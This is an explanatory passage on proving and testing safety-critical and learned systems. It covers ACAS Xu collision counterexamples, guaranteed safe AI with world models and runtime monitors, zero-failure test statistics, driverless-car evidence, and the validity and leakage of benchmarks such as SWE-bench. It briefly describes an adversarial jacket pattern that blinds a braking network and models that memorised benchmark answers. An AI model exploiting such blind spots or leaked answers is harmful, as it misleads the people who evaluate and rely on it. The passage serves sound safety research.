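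A verifier could correctly prove that the program divides correctly, applies the three rules correctly and bills exactly the difference for every possible income, even though the bill is unlawful. Hundreds of thousands of people in Australia received such bills. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it conceded in court that one such debt had no legal basis. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report, and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

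So the fault was known, and to find it someone had to compare the requirement with the statute, which is validation in the sense used here. A formal specification could have helped only if its author had written it from the statute. The property "the award for each fortnight depends only on the income earned in that fortnight" is easy to state, and averaging violates it whenever two people with the same income in a fortnight get different awards because their annual incomes differ.

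### Collisions under correct advice

The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance passed most of the checks that Katz and colleagues ran with Reluplex, but each check covered only a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the networks receive the positions and speeds of two aircraft and give advice, one aircraft turns as advised, and the networks receive the new positions one second later.

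Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft with the networks also keeps a constant speed and follows all advice immediately, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for weak turns and 3 for strong ones. They also assume perfect sensors. A flight begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. The flight counts as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same height.

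The analysis runs backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all possible collisions into groups by position, heading, speeds, last advice and whether the aircraft were at the same height throughout. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is exact, because the last advice determines the turn.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations and keep only the ones in which they really would have given that advice.
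4. Repeat from step 2. If nothing is left, no flight can end in this group of collisions. If the trail leads back beyond ten nautical miles, there is a flight that starts safely and ends in a collision.

Step 3 would involve infinitely many situations, so Bak and Tran first rounded the values that describe them, initially to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The networks then have to run on only a finite number of inputs, and no verifier has to analyze their layers. The results apply to a system with rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each counterexample on the original networks without rounding.

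The first counterexamples appeared within about a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one counterexample, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying one, the intruder is approaching from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the networks turn it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

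Further collisions occurred with a slow intruder. In one 159-second encounter, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where its numerical value jumps from −π to π, so the network's input changed sharply even though the aircraft's relative positions had barely changed. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump was the cause.

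The proven ban on "clear of conflict" for an intruder approaching from straight ahead shows why the earlier checks had not ruled out such cases. The ban applies only within 1,800 feet, which two aircraft closing at 1,900 feet per second cover in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 25 feet. If the two are at the same height, they will come far too close even if the networks satisfy the property.

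Requiring a turn at greater distances would not be enough either. A network that alternated each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would never advise "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight on. Safety depends on the whole sequence of advice and the motion it causes, which cannot be expressed as a property of one input and one output.

When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer rounding, they obtained a proof covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision. The proof holds for the version with rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft. Because both results assume ideal conditions, the collision is strong evidence against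 the networks, since sensor error or a slow pilot cannot explain it, but the proof does not cover an intruder that turns.

### Comparing a table with a formula

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues took another approach with ACAS X, the related system for airliners, which looks up its advice in tables and tells pilots to climb or descend. Without using the tables, they first derived a formula for the situations in which a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart, using a theorem prover for moving systems. They then compared the tables with the formula.

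In a simplified case, an intruder is at the same height as the aircraft, and the two will reach the same horizontal position in t seconds, when they must be at least 100 feet apart vertically. A climb of 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet per second, so advising it is safe if 25t ≥ 100, or at least four seconds ahead. A table entry that recommends this climb with three seconds left fails this condition. The real formulas also allow for the time a pilot needs to reach the new rate of climb.

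In the version they examined, Jeannin and colleagues found table entries that conflicted with their theorem. These conflicts need closer study, since later advice may still make the situation safe. The difficult proof about motion does not depend on the tables, so when the developers change the tables, they only need to repeat the comparison.

### Which pixels are a pedestrian?

Collision avoidance is a favourable case for proof because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The original braking network receives a picture, and no formula determines which pictures show a pedestrian. The requirement "if there is a pedestrian on the road, brake" therefore cannot be translated directly into a condition on pixels.

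Engineers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car. "The car never comes within two metres of a pedestrian" refers only to positions, so it doesn't require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues recommend such system-level specifications for this reason in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). But proving the statement still requires knowing which images the camera could produce when a pedestrian is at a given position.

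A generative model can link a proof to the conditions in which the system works. Researchers at Stanford University tried this on a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the image's appearance. A verifier can handle the combined network, which takes these four numbers and outputs a steering command. The verifier can then combine the result with a model of the aircraft's motion to check whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

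The proof covers every picture the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw skid marks or the shadow of a hangar, the proof doesn't cover pictures that contain them, and no verifier can detect that they are missing. Whether the network works on all real pictures therefore depends on whether the generator can produce all the real pictures that matter, which is still an empirical question. This second question is easier to investigate, because people can photograph a taxiway and look for the closest picture the generator can make.

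A specification can also let a trained network define a concept, so that "pedestrian" means whatever a separate classifier recognises as one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this below fully human-audited specifications on their scale of ways to write specifications. If both networks overlook people in wheelchairs, the property can hold for every picture even though the car fails to brake for them.

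A smaller problem arises even when the inputs are ordinary quantities such as distances, because networks usually receive scaled numbers. If 0 to 60,000 feet is scaled to 0 to 1, then 1,500 feet becomes 0.025. An engineer who types 0.25 by mistake gets a valid proof about an intruder 15,000 feet away. Matthew Daggitt and colleagues developed Vehicle, a specification language, to prevent such errors. The engineer writes the property in feet or metres and specifies the scaling, and the program translates the property into a query about the network's inputs. Vehicle can also pass the result to a theorem prover, which uses it in a proof about the complete system. However, Vehicle cannot supply a formula for inputs that are hard to define mathematically, such as a pedestrian.

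### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the connection between a proof and operating conditions explicit for AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic. They call systems built this way "guaranteed safe". A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

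The checks on single pieces of ACAS Xu advice lacked a world model. Without one, engineers can specify only which outputs go with which inputs. The proposal ranks world models from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have audited, up to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The British research funding agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop such components.

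One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The paper gives three replies of unequal strength. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee can weaken quickly. With ε at one in a thousand and one step per second, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after about 17 minutes. To guarantee 99% for an hour, ε has to be below about three in a million, and the only way to check that is to compare the model with the world.

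The second reply is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible in an unpredictable world. But a safety guarantee has to cover every possible route to harm, while a harmful plan needs only one that works. The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This seems right, and it would justify the effort even if it never led to a complete guarantee.

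People are the hardest part to model. The proposal suggests that the model can allow a set of behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. Choosing the set is difficult. If the model lets other drivers do anything, one of them can always ram the car, and no controller is safe. But if it assumes that they obey the traffic rules, the proof excludes much of what causes accidents.

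Andrew Dickson objected more broadly that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets", so there is nothing from which to derive a proof about, say, the effect of a molecule on a human body. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answered that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models and design rules. More importantly, he argued, engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones.

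The appeal to physics does not settle much. As another participant in the discussion objected, nobody has worked out how water freezes from the fundamental laws without using observations of water. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics does not supply. Omohundro's argument about design is better. The rounding step in Bak and Tran's collision avoidance system is a small example of such design, since it makes the networks behave like a large table that a computer can check.

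Design helps most when the property to be proved concerns the system itself, such as a lock opening only with the right key, and much less when the property is that the system does no harm elsewhere. A critic of Omohundro gave the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A proof that ruled this out would need a model of every server on the internet. Omohundro then described his aim more narrowly, as protecting software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI systems. That goal is compatible with Dickson's objection, because the designer of the infrastructure controls most of what the proof is about.

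### Assumptions that can turn out false

Any world model's assumptions become the "if" part of a theorem. Cohn noticed that these conditions are clear in the formal statement of a result but tend to be left out of summaries and advertising. For example, the proofs about Viper assumed that nobody resets the chip while it is processing an instruction.

One remedy is to give each assumption a measurable limit and to install a monitor, a program that compares the limit with what the sensors report during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their example of a self-driving car, where they check whether the car is still within its ODD. For the restricted proof about collision avoidance, the limits might be these:

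| Assumption in the proof | Measurable limit | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | The same range | Measured speed |
| The intruder flies straight | It turns by less than 0.5 degrees per second | Its successive positions |
| The aircraft follows advice at once | The turn begins within one second | Time of the advice and the aircraft's own heading |
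| The sensors are perfect | Two independent distance readings differ by less than 250 feet | Both readings |

Only the first limit comes from the proof. No instrument can confirm that an intruder is flying exactly straight, so the engineers have to choose a tolerance and repeat the proof for intruders that turn by up to that much. If the new proof fails, the original result depended on a condition that nobody can check.

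With such limits, measurements can show that the proof does not apply to a particular flight. The theorem states that if all the assumptions hold, the aircraft stay apart. If a monitor measures an intruder turning by 2 degrees per second, at least one assumption is false for this flight. The theorem is still true, but it no longer supports any conclusion about whether the aircraft will stay apart, although they may well do so.

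A breach has to be detected early enough to act on it. For example, the braking car at 20 metres per second is safe while a, the rate at which the brakes can slow it, is at least 5. If the car is on ice and a monitor detects slipping wheels and estimates that a has dropped to 2, the car has to slow to 8 metres per second before any obstacle appears. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a backup system to take over in advance, with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so that its guarantee still holds when the main system's no longer does.

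If the aircraft collide although no monitor reported a breach, a monitor may have missed one. The machine may also differ from its model in a way that nobody had listed as an assumption, for example because the chip and its description come from different documents. Or the verifier may have reported a false proof, which an independent proof checker can find. A log of the monitors' readings helps engineers decide between these explanations, because they can enter the recorded flight into the model and see at which second the model's behavior first differs from the aircraft's.

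## What can testing on samples establish?

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by running the finished system. To check the braking car, they can drive it towards dummies in many conditions and count how often it fails to stop. They don't need a formula for pictures of pedestrians or a model of the brakes. However, they observe only the cases they try, so they need statistics to draw conclusions about the rest.

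### Counting tests without a failure

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Once n is large enough to bring this down to 5%, a system with a failure rate of p or more would be unlikely to pass them all. A tester who sees n passes and no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The number of tests she needs is

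n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3/p.

For a failure rate of 0.001, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, with each hour counted as one test, she needs about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. For 99% confidence, she needs 4.6/p tests instead of 3/p. If she decides in advance to tolerate one failure, she needs about 4.7/p tests for 95% confidence.

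### Rates too low to test

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as the usual limit for civil aircraft. They consider it reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft contains many critical systems. But the aviation guidance of the time set no figure for software errors, because its writers had found no trustworthy way to confirm one.

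Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a limit ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail once every ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers repair the faults that tests reveal. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the flight requirement, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

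Testing has diminishing returns because frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. Reaching the higher figure took more than eleven times as much testing in total, for a less than fourfold improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

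Another idea is to have three teams write the same program independently and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to fail on the same ones.

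Measuring these joint failures directly has the original problem too. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

Systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown system at a nuclear plant, are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure drops to 1.3 years. Under British draft guidance from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure can support that figure. The general safety standard IEC 61508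 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

### The mileage of driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

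A perfect record is also the most favourable case. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

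Driverless taxis have since covered such distances while carrying passengers. Waymo (2026), which operates in several American cities, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Its figures for each city added up to 271 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles every three months, driving 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years, although the fleet may grow.

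These miles provide strong evidence about serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is probably less than a seventh of the human rate, if the comparison is fair. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, an 82% reduction.

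The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo's headline figure also combines deaths with serious injuries.

According to Quartz (2026), the research behind the March figures passed peer review, but analysts point out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore weak evidence about country roads. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but more in Austin.

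### What the calculation assumes

The formula 3/p depends on four assumptions:

- The tests are independent draws.
- The test inputs occur as often as they will in operation.
- The tester correctly judges every output.
- The system stays the same.

Engineers can easily violate the first assumption by testing on video. A 100-second recording of one pedestrian at 30 pictures per second yields 3,000 pictures. If the network detects her in the first picture, it will probably detect her in most of the others, so the 3,000 results provide little more evidence than a single result.

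Errors in judging outputs also weaken the result. If the tester overlooks half of all failures, 2,995 apparent passes support only a failure rate below 0.002, and she needs twice as many tests to support one below 0.001. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. A computer can judge outputs faster than a person, but if it runs a network trained on pictures similar to those used to train the tested network, both networks may overlook the same pedestrians.

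After any change to a system, the count of failure-free operation has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. The problem is worse for a learned system, because retraining may alter all its weights. A fleet's record over several years probably combines results from many versions of its software.

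The remaining assumption is that the test inputs are drawn from Q, the distribution of inputs in operation. A fixed set of tasks does not meet this assumption unless it was sampled from Q.

### A probability model of the operating conditions

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the choice of test inputs affects measured accuracy. A supplier promises that a classifier will correctly identify 90% of pictures of cats and dogs in Germany. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, and either could have obtained 90.7% by weighting the results for each animal by its share of the population.

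An ODD contains far more than two kinds of case. Wiesbrock describes it with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. In his example of an automatic train, the list includes track types, curves, signals, weather and cars on crossing roads. He divides each numerical property into ranges, for example 50 to 150 km/h for a "fast" vehicle. Each combination of ranges and other properties forms a class of situations, and each class has a probability in the model.

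No one could write down all these probabilities by hand. Engineers instead specify how often each value occurs on its own, and how the values depend on each other. Suppose half of all days are cold, it snows on 20% of days, and it snows only when it is cold. A program can then calculate the combinations:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 50% |

If the program treated temperature and snow as independent, it would give warm, snowy days a probability of 10%. Variables can also be related more loosely. For example, high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. To create a test, the program draws a class according to its probability and then picks exact values within the ranges, such as 87 km/h for a fast vehicle. A simulator can turn these values into pictures.

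The classes should be small enough that the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically, and recommends making the model as fine-grained as resources allow.

He also gives rules for when to stop testing. Let p0 be the highest acceptable failure rate. In one rule, the tester measures a failure rate p̂ with a margin of error d, which takes about

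n = (1.96/d)² × p̂

tests for 95% confidence. The system passes if p̂ is below p0 − d. With p0 = 0.001, a measured rate of 0.0005 and a margin of 0.0004, this takes about 12,000 tests.

Another rule also limits the risk of rejecting a good system. Suppose the tester expects a failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a system that fails at that rate and a 5% risk of accepting one that fails at 0.001. Wiesbrock's formula then requires about 31,500 tests, and the system can pass with up to about 22 failures. The zero-failure test needs only 2,995 tests, but 78% of the time it would reject a system with a failure rate of 0.0005.

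An average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one group is not. In Wiesbrock's example, a train's system may overlook at most one person in 100 million. It overlooks one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the limit. He therefore wants a separate test for each group. To show a rate of one in 100 million, each test would need about 300 million cases without a failure. Only a simulator could supply that many, and the result would then depend on how closely its pictures resemble real ones.

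The model's probabilities can also be wrong, especially for rare conditions. Suppose a system overlooks half of all people in thick fog at night and nobody otherwise. If 0.1% of encounters happen in such fog, as the model assumes, the system overlooks 0.05% of people, which is within a promised limit of 0.1%. If the true share is 0.3%, it overlooks 0.15% and exceeds the limit. Writing the probabilities down lets engineers compare them with weather records. Wiesbrock has not yet tried the method in depth on a specific AI system, and names this as his next step.

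### Does one counterexample matter?

Wiesbrock goes further and claims that only statistical methods can establish whether a learned system works well enough. Training fits the weights to examples, so some errors are always to be expected. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is not necessarily defective, since it may be right in 9,999 of 10,000 cases. Engineers also cannot fix such an error by finding and repairing a faulty line of code. He accepts that formal verification can provide evidence of robustness, but thinks it neglects the statistical nature of these systems.

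Testing on samples gives convincing evidence of average accuracy. A claim that a classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly allows 10% to be wrong, so one misclassified dog does not refute it. A verifier could not prove that the classifier is correct in general either, because cats are as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians are.

How a network's weights were produced does not limit how people can examine them, as the proofs about the collision avoidance networks show. These networks must never advise "clear of conflict" when a nearby intruder is approaching from straight ahead, and a single counterexample would show that a network breaks this rule. Random tests cannot establish that a network always obeys it, because the acceptable failure rate p is 0, and the number of failure-free tests needed, 3/p, is then not finite.

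People still have to decide whether a counterexample reveals a faulty network or, as with 35 of the collision avoidance networks, an overly strict property. If the network is at fault and engineers can't repair its weights, they can add a guard, which is a small, separately checked program that blocks or replaces forbidden outputs.

Average failure rates are also a poor guide when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. Suppose a pattern on a jacket makes the braking network fail to brake for the person wearing it. The pattern might appear by chance once in a billion encounters, too rarely to noticeably affect the measured failure rate, but someone who knows about it could print it on a thousand jackets.

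### Testing rare conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by choosing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation and correcting for this afterwards. If input x has probability Q(x) in operation and R(x) in the test, each failure on x has weight Q(x)/R(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens on ice, and the braking car hits the dummy in 1% of icy encounters and never otherwise. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so ordinary sampling would need about 5 million tests to produce 50 failures. If the tester makes half of all encounters icy, 10,000 tests include 5,000 on ice and produce about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, again one in 100,000.

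The saving depends on knowing where failures are likely. If the car also fails in low sun and the tester never includes low sun, the estimate leaves those failures out. The estimate also depends on Q. If ice is five times as common as the tester assumed, the estimate for icy roads is a fifth of what it should be.

### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets testers combine new results with what they already had reason to believe. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t0 hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

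t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To have the same chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

In the simplest version of the model with earlier evidence, that evidence counts as b additional hours without a failure, so b + t0 replaces t0. After a 1,000-hour test, a b of 9,000 raises the chance of lasting another 1,000 hours from 50% to 10,000/11,000, or 91%. But for a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, b has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

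Such a strong belief is hard to justify. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten products, and all ten proved extremely reliable. Even if the next product is just like the old ones, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will be as reliable at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, for someone with no other information. That leaves an 8% chance that it falls short.

### Searching for failures

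Testers who want to find a failure rather than estimate a failure rate can use earlier results to choose the next tests. They first need a score for how far a run is from violating the property. If two aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, the score is their smallest separation during the flight minus 500. A flight with a smallest separation of 3,000 feet scores 2,500, and a negative score means a violation. A search program simulates a flight, changes the starting positions or speeds, and continues from the changes that lower the score.

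This can be much faster than random testing, which would usually miss the failures of the two-unit network from the section on trained models even with 1,000 inputs. The property is again that the output y is at most 1.99, so the measure is 1.99 − y:

1. The search starts at the input (0.2, 0.3), where y is 0.5 and the measure is 1.49.
2. Raising the second input to 1 increases y to 1.2 and lowers the measure to 0.79.
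3. Raising the first input to 1 increases y to 2. The measure is now −0.01, so the search has found a counterexample.

The engineering literature calls this kind of search "falsification", but a search that finds no failure does not prove that the property holds. The search may reach a point where every small change raises the score, while the failure lies elsewhere. Scores close to a failure can also look safe, for example at 49 and 51 km/h if a program fails only when the measured speed is exactly 50 km/h. The score may also change abruptly, for instance where the angle to the intruder jumps in Bak and Tran's collision avoidance system, so a search that relies on gradual improvement could easily miss a collision.

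A guided search that finds no failure does not give a failure rate either. If 10,000 independent inputs drawn from Q produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. She cannot claim this after 10,000 steps of a guided search, because each step depends on the previous ones and the inputs do not follow Q.

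## What does a benchmark score establish?

Benchmark tasks do not follow Q either. Designers choose them because they are easy to collect, hard enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, or varied enough to cover a subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with a new language model, includes some safety tests that use conversations the company's existing models had handled badly. It therefore cautions that the error rates on these tests do not represent average use. Such a test can show whether a new model handles hard cases better, but an operator cannot use it to predict how often the model will fail in future use.

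### The error bar on a score of 80%

If a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, its score is 80% and the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. This calculation treats the 500 tasks as random draws from a larger pool of similar tasks. The interval describes how much the score might have changed with another 500 tasks from the same pool.

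The interval doesn't account for differences between the benchmark's tasks and the tasks in actual use, such as the wrong mix of cats and dogs in Wiesbrock's example. A model that solves 95% of 400 short software repairs and 20% of 100 long ones scores 80%. In a company where half of all repairs are long, it would solve 57.5% of repairs overall, far below the interval.

The interval is also too narrow if the tasks resemble each other, as frames from the same video do. If the 500 tasks came in groups of ten, and the model solved either all or none of each group, the margin of error would be 11 points.

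Comparisons are more precise, because two models can attempt the same tasks. If a second model scores 82%, treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a margin of 4.9 points. But suppose the second model solves 20 tasks that the first fails, fails 10 that the first solves, and matches it on all the others. The margin is then

1.96 × √(30 − 10²/500) / 500 = 0.021

or 2.1 points, which is still slightly more than the lead of 2 points.

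### Do the tasks measure what the name promises?

Many benchmarks are presented as measures of a broad quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that quality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% drew at least some tasks at random. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% included evidence of their validity.

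The choice of tasks can bias a score in ways that are easy to overlook. If a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the exam's writers will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is then little evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers.

GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, is one of the better cases. Its designers presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but each problem also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so we cannot tell from a wrong answer which skill was missing. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original ones had leaked into their training data.

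The percentages in the review are approximate. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most influential ones.

### Faulty marking and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks contains a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it was before the repair. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests used to check the result. These tests are a small specification, but the project's programmers wrote them to check their own repair.

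OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 existing tasks. Two years later it audited 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of them had serious faults. One test loads a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description.

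The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks and amounts to 82 of them, or 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and identified the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or task descriptions, so all three had been trained on some of this material. Gemini gave details of one repair when given only the task's identifier.

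OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The evidence for leaks is convincing, but the published audit does not include a count of the tasks each model memorized, so it cannot show how much the leaks raised the scores.

OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a parallel review by software engineers found 249. Some tests reject correct repairs, which can lower a score, and others accept incomplete repairs, which can raise it.

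The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower of the two counts. On that count, the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether through incomplete repairs, lucky guesses or leaked answers.

### The software around the model

A language model needs a harness to take a test, which is the software that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. The benchmark score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

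The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

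| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, appeared on the same day. The news site TNW had compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

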